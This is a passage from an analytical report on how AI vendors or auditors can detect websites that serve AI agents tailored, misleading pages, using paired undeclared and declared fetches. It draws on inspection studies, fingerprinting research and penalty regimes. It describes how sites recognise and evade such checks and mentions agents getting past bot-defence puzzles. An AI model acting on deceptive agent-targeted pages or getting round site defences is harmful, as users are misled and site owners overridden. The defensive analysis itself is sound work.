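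There is better evidence from African vendors who exchange cash for electronic money on customers' phones, but it concerns other remedies. Some of these vendors overcharge, and J-PAL's *Decreasing Mobile Money Vendor Misconduct through Information Sharing in Ghana* cites misconduct rates of up to 32% in Uganda and 42% in Nigeria. In a pilot study in Ghana, described in Annan's *Fraud on Mobile Financial Markets*, trained auditors measured overcharging by making real transactions with vendors. Annan's *Misconduct and Reputation under Imperfect Information* (2025) then tested information programmes aimed at both vendors and customers. They cut misconduct by 21 percentage points, or 72%, which implies a fall from about 29% to 8%. Another Ghanaian trial, described in IPA's *Increasing Mobile Money Competition to Improve Services*, halved misconduct by bringing new vendors into rural communities.

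Neither trial used covert checks as the remedy. J-PAL explains that vendors can overcharge partly because customers don't know the official prices. Someone whose agent reports a hotel price often doesn't know the public price either. If the agent showed her the price with a link to the public page, she could check it herself. That might deter a site from misquoting prices with fewer resources than a second fetch would need, though few users are likely to follow the link.

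### Surprise inspections in Chilean fish markets

The best evidence on unpredictable checks comes from Chile, which bans the sale of hake, a popular and overfished species, every September. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the national fisheries authority to randomise inspections during the 2015 ban across 106 circuits, groups of vendors who move together between street markets. Inspectors visited 39 circuits on a regular schedule and 44 on days the researchers chose at random, and left the other 23 alone. The researchers also varied whether inspectors came once a week or more often. Vendors caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

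The inspectors worked openly. To measure illegal sales, the researchers sent 29 mystery shoppers, who asked for hake even when none was on display. Most were women between 40 and 50, because they looked like typical customers. The table shows the change in the share of stalls selling hake compared with uninspected circuits, where sales also fell a lot once the inspections began.

| Type of inspection | Change in share selling hake | Statistically different from zero? |
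|---|---|---|
| Regular schedule | −6 points | No |
| Random days | −19 points | Yes |
| More than once a week | −7 points | No |
| Once a week | −16 points | Borderline |

The gap between regular and random schedules is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.036). Vendors who had seen inspectors at only one of their markets, always on the same weekday, went on selling at the others. This agrees with the prediction of von Stengel's model for a violator who can see past inspections and choose when to break the rules. The difference between frequent and infrequent visits could easily be chance. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suggest that each extra visit taught vendors more about how inspectors worked, which would explain why vendors visited more often sold more hake by the end of the month.

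The vendors learned to hide fish in coolers behind the stall, or to put fresh fish on ice and claim they had frozen it in August, before the ban. Inspectors were lenient about frozen hake. By the last week, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits used one of these tricks. Inspections cut sales of hake on open display by 18 percentage points. Sales of all hake fell by only 13 points, which is not statistically different from zero. An authority that relied on what its inspectors could see would therefore have overestimated its success.

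An AI company that runs spot checks could make the same mistake if it caught fewer sites over time and took that as proof that tailoring was declining. Sites might have stopped tailoring, or they might have learned to do it in ways the comparison misses. To find out, the company would need a separate group to measure tailoring with its own disguise and its own way of comparing pages. The mystery shoppers in Chile provided this kind of independent measurement.

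The trial also tested an easier alternative. In some municipalities the authority sent letters, handed out flyers and put up posters asking people not to eat hake in September. Sales of any hake fell by about 13 percentage points there, and vendors in places that had only the campaign did not start hiding or freezing fish. The government later chose to expand the campaign.

### Inspections on a published schedule

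For many years the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has published an annual calendar of the days on which it will measure air pollution. Many of its monitoring sites collect samples only every sixth day, because daily sampling costs about twice as much. Random days would have been harder to administer.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used daily satellite images to estimate particle pollution on the other five days, based on how much sunlight the particles blocked. Between 2001 and 2013, pollution around 1,193 of these sites was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the usual one between weekdays and weekends.

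That small difference is an average that includes many places with no reason to cheat. The EPA decides county by county whether the air meets the legal standard, and a county that fails can lose federal road money and faces tighter rules on its factories. The gap was more than 7% where the previous month's reading had been above the annual standard, and there was no gap where the air was well within the limit.

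Several other results strongly suggest that the schedule causes the gap. Zou found no gap at sites with daily monitoring. At 490 monitoring sites that the authorities later closed, the gap was 2.1% before the closure and disappeared afterwards, because pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored. There was also no gap around more than 800 monitors for hazardous pollutants, most of which followed the same schedule but had no legal limit to enforce. Knowing when a measurement will take place apparently changes behaviour only if a bad result has consequences.

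Local governments probably took part. When they expect bad air, many issue public warnings, asking people to drive less and save energy, and they were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitoring day. Zou estimates that the monitoring calendar influenced about 100 of 6,232 warnings, too few to account for the whole gap. Wood-product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity and can cut back for a day, were common in the counties with the largest gaps.

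Monitoring every third day instead of every sixth reduced the gap to less than 0.3%, which is not statistically different from zero. So a predictable checker can do better just by checking more often, though Zou found signs that some areas still gamed the three-day schedule.

A website can respond to a schedule much more precisely than a county, which has to persuade thousands of drivers and factories to cut back for a day. If a web checker made its undeclared fetches at a fixed hour, a site that discovered the hour could serve AI agents tailored pages for the other 23 and lose almost nothing.

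When the inspected party runs the equipment, as local agencies do with many air monitors, it can also cheat by not taking measurements at bad times. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for monitors that stopped working when their county expected bad air. One in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, they found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. A website can't switch off somebody else's checker, but it can return an error instead of a page. A checker should therefore compare how often its fetches fail when tailoring would be profitable, such as on a hotel's busiest weekends, with how often they fail at other times.

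### Announced and unannounced hospital visits

Not every comparison favours unannounced inspections. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial in 23 Danish public hospitals. Each hospital was given a date for a meeting with the surveyors and expected the inspection two days before that meeting. The surveyors came when expected at 11 hospitals and about three months early at the other 12. They rated the departments they visited on 113 indicators of good practice, producing more than 16,000 ratings.

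The researchers had expected surprise visits to reveal about five percentage points more failures. Hospitals inspected without notice met the standards only 0.6 points less often than those given notice, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.54). The confidence interval runs from 2.5 points worse to 1.3 points better, so the trial rules out the large effect they expected but not a small one.

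The hospitals had little to gain from preparing, because the researchers had agreed not to publish the results or use them for accreditation, an official certificate of quality. Managers who disliked the paperwork may have ignored the visit. Hospitals in both groups also met about 96% of the standards, so they had few failures to hide. An earlier Australian pilot study, which Ehlers and colleagues cite, suggested that more organisations would miss the accreditation threshold if surveyors came at short notice.

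Perhaps the Danish hospitals didn't prepare because nothing depended on the result, which would fit Zou's finding that counties reacted to the monitoring schedule only where a bad reading could have consequences for them. Hospitals also can't retrain their staff overnight, whereas a site that tailors its pages can stop within seconds. Advance notice would therefore probably help a website much more than it helped the hospitals, at least once a penalty was in place.

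### What carries over to web checks

Checks have to be unpredictable in what they cover as well as when they happen. The Chilean vendors kept selling at markets that the inspectors skipped, and a site could similarly keep targeting AI agents on its non-English pages or mobile versions if checkers never fetched them.

The checker should also write its script before it fetches anything, as the FCA did with its questions and ratings. The script should list the facts to compare on each kind of page (for a hotel, perhaps the price, cancellation terms and star rating) and specify how large a difference counts. If a checker compares 20 facts and each has a 1% chance of differing for an innocent reason, about 18% of honest pairs will differ in at least one. A checker that decides afterwards which differences matter could therefore accuse almost any site it disliked. The requests should vary, though,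 because a site may learn to recognise a visitor that always behaves the same way.

A program can make thousands of paired fetches in an hour, whereas the FCA's shoppers had 298 conversations and the Chilean ones made about 900 visits during the ban. With 3,300 pairs for one site instead of 33, a measured rate of 30% would be accurate to within about 1.6 percentage points. A web checker could therefore judge individual sites, while the FCA's exercise was too small to judge individual banks. That many requests would be conspicuous at a small site, though, and Microsoft's disguised visits annoyed site owners partly because there were so many.

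A fetch also leaves better evidence than a shopper, who has to remember what the adviser said. But a shopper can ask a follow-up question when an answer sounds evasive, and the FCA learned a lot from what happened after the prompt. A plain fetch gets only one page. If a site tailors only what an agent sees after entering travel dates or putting something in a basket, the checker has to take those steps too, in both versions, without buying anything.

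## Whether a site can recognise the check

A paired fetch is informative only if the site recognises neither request as part of a check. An operator who recognises either one can make the two copies match.

Suppose a hotel serves AI agents a tailored page. If the undeclared fetch looks automated, the hotel can send it the agents' page. If the declared fetch looks like a checker's, the hotel can send it the page that people see. Either way, the two copies match, and the checker records the site as honest.

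The undeclared fetch is harder to disguise, because a program has to pass for a person. The declared fetch is openly an agent's and only has to resemble the vendor's other visits. A vendor can ensure this by pairing undeclared fetches with visits its agents are already making for users, so that every declared fetch is a real visit. An outside auditor has to send an agent on visits made only for the check. If that agent opens 300 hotel room pages in a row and never enters a travel date, the site's operator has good reason to suspect it.

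### How recognition lowers the detection probability

Let *u* be the probability that the site recognises the undeclared fetch as automated, and *v* the probability that it recognises the declared fetch as a check. Let *c* be the probability that the comparison notices the difference when the checker does receive two different copies. If recognising one half has no bearing on recognising the other, then

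d = c × (1 − u) × (1 − v).

The earlier example, which did not account for recognition, had a gain of 10 cents, a penalty of $10 and a detection probability of 50%. The table keeps those numbers, with the 50% as *c*, and shows how many declared visits the checker must pair to deter tailoring. The last column assumes that 0.9% of checks on honest sites raise a false flag, which carries the same penalty.

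| Undeclared fetches recognised | Declared checks recognised | d | Rate needed | Rate needed with false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 2% | 2.04% |
| 60% | 0% | 20% | 5% | 5.2% |
| 60% | 20% | 16% | 6.25% | 6.6% |
| 95% | 20% | 2% | 50% | 91% |
| 99% | 20% | 0.4% | no rate is enough | no rate is enough |

The checker can make up for moderate recognition by checking three times as often, but the scheme fails when recognition is near-perfect. In the last row, the tailoring site even gets fewer flags than an honest one, because it takes care to send the checker matching copies and the honest site doesn't.

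An operator, or the company that sells him detection software, usually either knows a disguise or doesn't, but the table treats recognition as random on each visit. If 60% of sites can recognise the checker's disguise, *d* is zero at those sites and 50% at the rest. Raising the checking rate from 2% to 5% would then deter no more sites, because 2% already deters the sites that can't recognise the check and no rate deters the others.

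Timing can also give a check away, however good the disguise. Suppose a page gets one human visitor an hour, and the checker always sends its browser request within ten seconds after its declared agent request. If 200 of 10,000 declared visits are checks, a person will arrive within ten seconds after the agent in about 27 of the other 9,800. When the operator sees a browser request that soon after an agent's, there is therefore an 88% chance that the visit is a check. On a page that gets a person every ten seconds, the chance is only 3%.

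Sending the undeclared request before the declared one doesn't help on the rarely visited page. The operator can choose not to tailor the page whenever a browser has just visited, and he loses about 2% of his tailored visits by doing so. The checker could wait a random number of hours between the two requests, but a price may change in that time, so prices on rarely visited pages are hard to check.

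### What gives an automated visitor away

To recognise a program that doesn't announce itself, a site combines many small signs, a technique called fingerprinting. Some signs come with the first request. The IP address shows whether the visitor is in a data centre or a home. To set up an encrypted connection, the visitor's software lists the encryption methods it supports, and the list and its order vary between programs. Other signs appear only after the page has loaded, when a script can collect details of the browser's fonts, screen and graphics hardware and record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse.

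For a spot check, the early signs matter most, because the server has to decide which version of the page to send when the request arrives. It can use later signs only to change the page after sending it or to choose the next page.

Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, examined what a site can learn about a visitor without watching their behaviour. They sent six AI agents and some older automation tools to test sites they had built, and analysed 1,383 visits. They could tell all six agents from people and from one another. But the people were the researchers, browsing on two laptops, so the result doesn't show how often a site would mistake an ordinary customer for a program.

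The results for the encryption setup are more encouraging for a checker. ChatGPT's agent, which runs in the cloud, had a pattern that no other tool shared. Agents that ran in ordinary Chrome on a local machine had the same patterns as a person using Chrome, so a site would need other signs to tell them apart. A checker that uses a real browser on a real computer therefore needs no extra disguise for its encryption setup.

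Software is often flagged or blocked more when it tries to hide. Browser Use, an agent with a cloud service, normally reached the test sites through 35 networks, and a reputation service flagged 2% of its addresses as abusive. In stealth mode it used three networks, and the service flagged 98%. Another tool, Crawl4AI, altered its headers and browser settings in stealth mode, and defences that had let the normal version through blocked the stealth version. Fayolle and colleagues suggest that such changes create inconsistencies that real browsers don't have.

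A site can recognise agents better if it watches them for longer. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Vekaria and Shafiq (2026) had seven agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum on an instrumented website. They trained a classifier that identified all seven agents, whereas Cloudflare's free bot management blocked only Manus, which identifies itself. The agents' behaviour gave the best clues. Their mouse pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, and several agents pasted text into a form or filled it in by script where a person would type.

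A one-off check gives a site little behaviour to observe. The FP-Agent classifier's F1 score fell from almost 1 to about 0.8 when it used only browser characteristics. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false positives, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Some agents shared an identical browser fingerprint. On a task the classifier had not seen in training, its score on behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, but it scored above 0.93 when it also used browser characteristics.

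In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report 100% accuracy on six agent frameworks, again because of the agents' behaviour. They ran each framework 30 times on one test site. The F1 score was 0.74 with only the encryption setup and 0.79 with only the headers. After three requests, the F1 score with all the signs together was just over 0.6.

Those averages cover ten kinds of visitor, including three traditional crawlers, but an operator only needs to separate people from programs. The early signs did better at that, with a score of 0.97 for recognising people by their encryption setup. However, all thirty participants used a laptop belonging to the researchers, who wanted to keep the participants' own addresses out of the logs, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the laptop. When Kang and colleagues removed the features most likely to reveal the machine,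 the score fell to 0.84.

A checker could avoid many of the agents' mistakes by using an ordinary browser. Three of the frameworks sent requests that always identified the browser as running without a window, and they left out the header that states the user's language. Browser Use broke the rules for the headers that indicate why a browser is requesting a file in 89% of its requests.

No study tested a browser prepared to pass for a person during a single page load, so *u* is still unknown for a careful checker. The 100% results probably overstate *u*, because the agents in these tests mostly weren't hiding and the classifiers had trained on the same agents they had to recognise. But a site may well recognise an off-the-shelf agent used for the undeclared half of the check.

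Some evidence also suggests that live websites already react to automation. In *Beyond the Landing Page*, Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026) visited the same 875 pages with two versions of a crawler. Scripts requested the name of the graphics hardware on 1.3% of pages when the browser started normally, and on 44.8% when the automation tool Playwright started it. Some scripts from the same Google advertising servers ran in both versions but requested it only in the Playwright one. The researchers think these scripts were probably trying to detect bots, though the two versions also differed in how they imitated human behaviour.

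An operator who acts on signs that a visit is a check will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a page gets 1,000 visits a day from ordinary-looking browsers, two of the visits are checks, and his software flags 90% of checks and 1% of people. If he sends flagged visitors the agents' page, about two checkers and ten customers will get it each day. The customers won't care if that page only has more flattering adjectives, but if it quotes a higher price, some of them may notice that the page changes between visits. The more a tailored page would upset people, the surer the operator has to be before he shows it to an undeclared visitor. This is why the server in the attack Zychlinski describes sends the harmless page to every visitor it can't classify.

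### Volkswagen and Uber

According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen for years sold some diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls on fully only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. The software could recognise a test because laboratories follow a fixed procedure, in which a car on rollers goes through a prescribed series of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel. Cars are hardly ever driven that way on a road.

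Repeating the official test could not have exposed Volkswagen's software. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, doubts about how much the cars emitted in actual use came in 2014 from a West Virginia University team and its partner, the International Council on Clean Transportation. American and Californian regulators then investigated. By September 2015, Volkswagen had admitted installing the software in nearly half a million cars, according to Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*. The cars covered model years 2009 to 2015, so the software had gone undetected for about six years.

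The tests that Uber evaded with its Greyball tool are closer to a covert web check, because the testers were pretending to be customers. In some cities where Uber operated without permission, officials ordered rides through its app to catch the drivers. Uber looked for signs that an account belonged to an official, such as somebody opening the app repeatedly near a government building or a payment card linked to an institution that served city employees or police. The app then showed these people cars that didn't exist, or no cars at all. The *New York Times* reported the programme in March 2017, based on accounts from current and former employees, and Uber then said it would stop using the tool against local officials.

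The officials had disguised their reason for ordering a ride, but not the details of their phones and bank cards. A web checker could make the same mistake by perfecting its User-Agent string but sending every request from its office. Repeating the same test didn't help in either case, but a different kind of measurement or an insider willing to talk did.

### Making the check harder to recognise

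Running the undeclared fetch in real people's browsers, much as Invernizzi and colleagues proposed for search engines, is the closest equivalent to measuring a car's emissions on the road. A volunteer installs an extension that occasionally opens a page in the background and sends the checker a copy. The request comes from a home address through a real browser, so the site's operator can't treat it as a bot without treating many customers the same way. A thousand volunteers, each allowing five fetches a day, would be enough to pair 2% of 250,000 declared visits.

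Volunteers would need to know that the site records their IP addresses and that some pages the extension opens may be malicious. To protect their privacy, the extension would have to fetch pages without their cookies, which would make the browser look slightly less like a regular customer's. Nobody would be scrolling or moving the mouse either, so a site that waits for such activity before it changes the page could still spot the check.

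Using many network locations is easier, since companies sell access to home connections around the world. But this hides only the address, which is one of many signs a site can use. Fayolle and colleagues could still tell the agents Browser Use and Skyvern from people in their tests, although both agents used more than 30 networks.

Certificate authorities, which issue the certificates that let a browser confirm it has reached the right website, have experience of checking sites from places they don't disclose. Before Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, issues a certificate, it can ask the applicant to put a particular file on the site and then fetch it. An attacker who diverted internet traffic near Let's Encrypt could answer in the site's place and get a certificate for it. Since 2020, Let's Encrypt has therefore fetched the file from several places at once and required most of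 the answers to agree. It doesn't publish the addresses it uses, and it changes them.

Let's Encrypt does not publish the addresses it checks domains from. Some site owners dislike this because they want to open their firewalls to Let's Encrypt and nobody else. A dishonest site would want the same kind of list from a web checker. The secrecy is only partial, because anyone can request a certificate for their own domain and read the addresses in their logs, and the requests carry Let's Encrypt's name. The system works because an attacker would have to divert traffic in several places at once, which is much harder than knowing where the requests come from. A site that tailors its pages does not face this obstacle, because it receives every request directly.

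A checker could copy the idea of several simultaneous views by sending three undeclared fetches, each with a different disguise. If the site recognises each with a probability of 60%, at least one goes unrecognised 78% of the time, compared with 40% for a single fetch. In the table's third row, this would raise *d* from 16% to 31% and cut the required rate from 6.25% to 3.2%. But at three fetches per check, the checker would make 9.6 undeclared fetches for every 100 declared visits, compared with 6.25 at one fetch per check. The checker does better to use one disguise per check and change it from check to check. This also works against sites that always recognise a particular disguise, since they won't recognise all of them.

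Sending several differently disguised fetches at once is still worth doing occasionally, because it shows which disguises no longer work. If one undeclared copy matches the agents' page and another matches what a volunteer sees, the site has recognised the first disguise, and the checker has also caught the site tailoring its content. Between these tests, the checker can try its browsers on its own test sites, protected by commercial bot detection, as Fayolle and colleagues did with their agents. Zychlinski points to a more flexible tool, PhishParrot, which uses a language model to adjust a crawler's address and browser details to resemble those of the people a phishing site targets.

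### Blocked checks

A site can block a suspicious visitor instead of sending it the agents' page. The checker then has no second copy to compare and so no evidence, but it knows the check failed. If the site sends matching copies, the checker gets a false result.

Much of this blocking is innocent. Sakib and colleagues visited 2,000 popular websites with several kinds of automated browser and compared some of the results with the browsing of 26 people. Every type of automated browser was refused 5% to 8% of the time on home pages. Differences appeared further into a site. On sites where each crawler opened at least six pages, Chromium controlled by Playwright was refused on 0.2% of first pages and 10.4% of later ones. On inner pages that both people and the crawlers visited, people were refused at most 0.4% of the time, while the three browsers that used standard Playwright were refused 3.9%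 to 7.2% of the time.

Replacing Playwright with Patchright, a version altered to be harder to detect, removed most of the increase. False browser details and simulated mouse movements made almost no difference. A checker that tested its disguise only on home pages would therefore overestimate how well it worked. These figures are too low, because the researchers counted only two standard refusal codes and some sites refused visitors in other ways.

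Accidental blocking weakens deterrence only slightly. If 7.2% of undeclared fetches fail at random, *d* falls from 50% to 46%, and the checker has to pair 2.2% of visits instead of 2%. Deliberate blocking weakens it far more. An operator who tailors his pages could show a puzzle to every undeclared visitor he finds suspicious. People would solve it and see the normal page, most checkers would fail, and he would look like an honest owner trying to keep out scrapers.

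A refusal doesn't prove that a site tailors its content, and a high refusal rate is only slightly better evidence. Chromium was refused on 21.6% of the inner pages that Cloudflare delivered and 4.3% of the others, so the rate depends heavily on which protection service a site uses. A better response to a refusal is to try again through a volunteer's browser. If that isn't possible, a vendor could mark the site as unchecked and have its agent tell the user before she buys anything there. Honest sites would then have a reason to let some checks through, and the vendor would not have accused anyone.

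Some agents can get past the puzzles. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, the open-source agent OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome both got through every defence when they used Sonnet 4.5. Whether a checker should bypass a site's barriers against bots is a separate question, and many site owners would object.

### Pages tailored for one customer

Disguising the check doesn't help when the site tailors a page to a logged-in customer's agent, as in the earlier airline example. A checker without the customer's login can't fetch that page, so *d* is zero whatever the checking rate.

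The customer could fetch the page herself, but the site can link the two visits through her account. If it showed her agent a price of $220 a few minutes ago, it can show her $220 as well, even if it would have charged her $200 without an agent. The two copies would then match even though the price was tailored.

An auditor can get round this by recruiting customers who were about to buy something anyway, randomly assigning half to use an agent and half their own browser, and comparing the prices the two groups are charged. If prices for the same item vary between customers by a standard deviation of $40, he needs about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average surcharge of $10. He should use real customers' accounts, because new accounts with no purchase history would stand out much as the officials' accounts did at Uber.

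This would show that a shop charges agents more on average, but not that it tailored a page for one particular person, such as a journalist or a competitor's buyer. That person can use only the evidence she collects herself. If her agent keeps a copy of every page it acts on, she can compare the copies with the bill, or with what a colleague was offered on a different account. Some differences will have innocent explanations, and a single case will rarely prove anything.

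## What a caught site stands to lose

Even a perfectly disguised check will deter nobody unless being caught carries a penalty. The examples so far set that penalty, *F*, at $10, an invented figure. The real penalty depends on who catches the site, because search engines, agent vendors and regulators control different sanctions.

### Removal from search results

Google's spam rules let it rank a site lower for cloaking or remove it from search results. The rules also forbid attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in Google Search, which Google made explicit on 15 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). But they protect only Google's own results. A hotel that sends ChatGPT a tailored page but sends Google's crawler the same page it sends people doesn't obviously break the cloaking rule, though Google reserves the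 right to act against any spam it finds.

The best-known removal is of BMW's German site, bmw.de, in 2006. Google's crawler got a page about new cars, while a script immediately sent people's browsers to a completely different address, as Cutts explained in *Ramping up on international webspam*. BMW told DW that it wasn't misleading anyone about content and expected to be back within days. The site returned after three days, according to Search Engine Watch's *Welcome Back To Google, BMW* (2006). Cutts had written that Google would probably need to know who created the pages and have some assurance that the pages wouldn't reappear. Multichannel Merchant's *Google's Catch-and-Release of a Few Black Hats* (2006) found no word on whether Google ever got those details.

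Some other sites waited longer to return. Search Engine Watch counted 42 days for WhenU, an advertising-software company, and two days or less for WordPress, the blogging software. Cutts mentioned another car maker that had served 28 days of a 30-day removal for hidden text. Small sites could expect to be removed for two to three weeks for hidden text, and for six to eight weeks for the most severe penalties. When readers complained about BMW's quick return, Cutts answered that removing spam had to be weighed against removing sites that many people search for by name.

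These are a few old cases, picked by a writer who was arguing that big companies get off lightly, but agent vendors would face the same problem. An agent that refuses to open a hotel's site is not much use to someone who has asked it to book a room there.

Even a three-day removal can make it unprofitable for a site to tailor pages to agents. Suppose a site normally makes $1 from each agent visit and $1.10 when it tailors the page. Three days without agents cost it as much as the extra income from 30 days of tailoring, whatever its traffic, because both amounts are proportional to the number of visits. Tailoring therefore loses money if the site is caught, on average, before it has done it for 30 days.

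### What agent vendors can do

A vendor can respond to a caught site without banning it. The vendor's agent can rank the site lower among its suggestions, warn the user, or ignore the page served when the agent identifies itself and use the one served when it doesn't. The last option removes what the site would have gained from that visit without accusing anyone.

Shops do have ChatGPT rules to break, despite King's remark that it has no guidelines for site owners. OpenAI's *Commerce policies*, updated on 29 September 2026, require truthful listings and forbid merchants to misrepresent prices, availability or a product's main characteristics. OpenAI may remove listings or restrict a merchant "for any reason". The policies do not forbid showing agents and people different pages. This omission matters little if the agents' page contains a lie, which the policies already prohibit, but it matters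 more if every statement on that page is true and the bad reviews are left out.

Merchants who send OpenAI a product feed, a regularly updated file of their goods and prices, also agree to terms that OpenAI (2026) published in June. They promise that the information is complete, correct and current, and they must help fix any discrepancy between the feed and their own website when OpenAI asks. Comparing the feed with the website is close to a paired fetch, with the feed in place of the declared copy. OpenAI's *Ad policies* similarly prohibit advertisements that lead to a page for a different product, and OpenAI lets ChatGPT users report products with wrong information.

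These rules cover only businesses that sell or advertise through OpenAI. A job candidate with an online résumé has not agreed to them, and neither has a newspaper whose articles an agent opens. OpenAI could have its agents avoid these pages, but it could hardly claim that the owners had broken a promise.

### Consumer-protection fines

Regulators can impose much larger penalties than a vendor can. In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover for breaches of consumer law, including misleading practices (Ashurst, *Free agent*, 2026). A hotel chain with a turnover of £50 million could be fined up to £5 million. The regime began in April 2025, according to Pinsent Masons. SCL's *CMA issues guidance on agentic AI and consumer law* adds that a trader may have to compensate customers.

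EU countries set their own fines, but when their authorities act together against a cross-border infringement, a 2019 directive requires them to allow a maximum fine of at least 4% of the trader's turnover in the countries affected. If the turnover is unknown, the maximum must be at least €2 million.

The maximum US fine is $53,088 per violation, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, part of an unofficial but continuously updated online version of federal regulations. It has stood since January 2025. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can't normally fine a company for deceptive advertising alone. Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Can You Buy for $51,744*, a law firm's post from before the latest increase, explains that the advertiser must have broken a specific FTC rule or a consent order, which is a settlement with the agency. National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates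 Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) lists a rule on reviews and testimonials among those that carry fines. A shop that showed agents invented reviews might therefore face a fine for a first offence. A hotel that gave them a false star rating would more likely get an order to stop, and a fine only if it disobeyed.

All these laws protect consumers, but a tailored page deceives a program. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) says that UK consumer law applies whether people or AI make the decisions, but it is discussing businesses whose own agents mislead customers and doesn't consider sellers who mislead a customer's agent.

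There is a good argument that the law covers this too. According to the CMA, recent enforcement shows that the effect on consumers' decisions matters more than the novelty of the technology. If an agent repeats a false claim and its user books the room because of it, the hotel has influenced her decision just as if she had read the claim herself. The hotel could respond that its public page was accurate and that she saw the correct terms before she paid. That defence would be weaker if the agent had paid without asking her. Until a regulator or court decides such a case, a checker can't assume that a site it catches will be fined.

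The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says businesses are responsible if an AI agent they use does something illegal. A company that sells a shopping agent might have to answer for false claims the agent passes on, which would give it a reason to check them.

### Becker's case for high fines and few checks

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker made the case for punishing heavily and checking rarely. To someone who cares only about average gains and losses, a 1% chance of losing $1,000 is as bad as a 10% chance of losing $100. The rare, heavy fine is cheaper for the authority, because catching ten times as many offenders takes more police and court time, while a larger fine costs almost nothing extra to collect. The fine itself isn't wasted, since the money passes from the offender to the state. The cheapest way to reach a given level of deterrence is therefore to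 raise the fine as far as possible and check less often. If offenders dislike risk, the rare heavy fine deters them even more than the frequent small one.

In the running example, with a gain of 10 cents and a detection probability of 50%, a $10 penalty requires checks on 2% of visits. At one cent a check, that costs $200 per million visits. With a penalty of $53,088, checking one in about 265,000 visits would be enough, which costs about four cents per million visits.

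Becker's argument is strongest where checks are expensive, as they are for a tax office that spends thousands of dollars on a face-to-face audit. Applying it here would save only $200 per million visits, so a checker gains little by seeking the heaviest penalty available, and heavy penalties also cause problems.

A caught operator can't lose more than he has. Suppose a fake shop makes an average of $10 from each tailored visit, because a few of the agents' users pay for goods that never arrive. If its operator has hidden his name and would lose only a $100 website, the checker must pair more than 20% of visits to deter him, and raising the maximum legal penalty would not lower that percentage.

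Heavy penalties also fall on honest sites by mistake. If the checker raises the penalty and checks proportionally less, false alarms cost honest sites the same on average, but fewer sites are hit and each loses more. Take an honest hotel with 10,000 agent visits a year and the 0.9% error rate from Invernizzi and colleagues. With a $10 penalty, it can expect about two false flags a year, costing $18. With a $1,000 penalty and a hundredth of the checks, it will probably never be flagged, but about one such hotel in 55 will lose $1,000 each year. Insurers could in principle spread that risk, but a small hotel might simply block AI agents.

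A third difficulty is that applying the same penalty to every offence can lead a site to choose the more harmful one. Suppose a site can earn 12 cents a visit by giving agents a more flattering description, or 35 cents by misquoting the price. The checker can take away at most $30, and each tailored visit has a 1% chance of being caught. If both offences carry the $30 penalty, the average penalty is 30 cents a visit. The flattering description then loses 18 cents a visit and the false price earns 5 cents, so the site misquotes the price. If the checker cuts the penalty for flattery to $5, flattery earns 7 cents a visit and becomes the more profitable choice. Users are still misled, but less harmfully. Economists call the incentive to choose a smaller offence over a larger one marginal deterrence.

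The lower penalty will lead some sites that could never have got away with a false price to start describing themselves too favourably. A checker that can deter both offences should do so. The comparison will also probably catch a changed price more often than a change of tone, so the worse offence would be riskier even if the penalties were equal.

### Why bans fail against sites that can return

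A ban applies to a domain name, so the operator can register another one. Designers of volunteer computing faced the same problem. In projects such as SETI@home, people lent their idle computers to process radio-telescope data, and anyone could join, including people who deliberately sent back false results. Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* analyses a remedy called spot-checking, in which the server checks each piece of work with probability *q*. When it catches a false result, it discards everything the worker has sent, has others redo it, and permanently blacklists the worker if possible.

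Let *f* be the share of workers who are saboteurs and *n* the number of pieces each worker handles. Sarmenta states that with blacklisting, the share of false results that survive is at most roughly

1/(q × n × e) × f/(1 − f),

where *e* is the constant 2.718. A short calculation gives the same result. A saboteur who falsifies a share *s* of his work gets through *n* pieces uncaught with a probability of about e^(−qsn). The share of his results that are false and also survive is therefore s × e^(−qsn) on average. This is largest when s = 1/(qn), where it equals 1/(qne). Honest workers make up 1 − f of the total and never drop out, which accounts for the remaining factor.

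So the saboteur does best by cheating rarely, and the more work he does, the more rarely he has to cheat. If he can rejoin under a new identity, he does only *l* pieces of work before leaving, and the limit becomes roughly f/(q × l). The table shows both limits when 5% of workers are saboteurs and the server checks 1% of the work.

| Can a caught worker return? | Pieces done under one identity | Most false results that survive |
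|---|---|---|
| No | 1,000 | 0.19% |
| No | 10,000 | 0.019% |
| Yes | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Yes | 200 | 2.5% |
| Yes | 100 | 5% |

The last figure is what the server would get if every saboteur always cheated and nobody checked. A saboteur who changes his name often enough can therefore make the formula's guarantee worthless.

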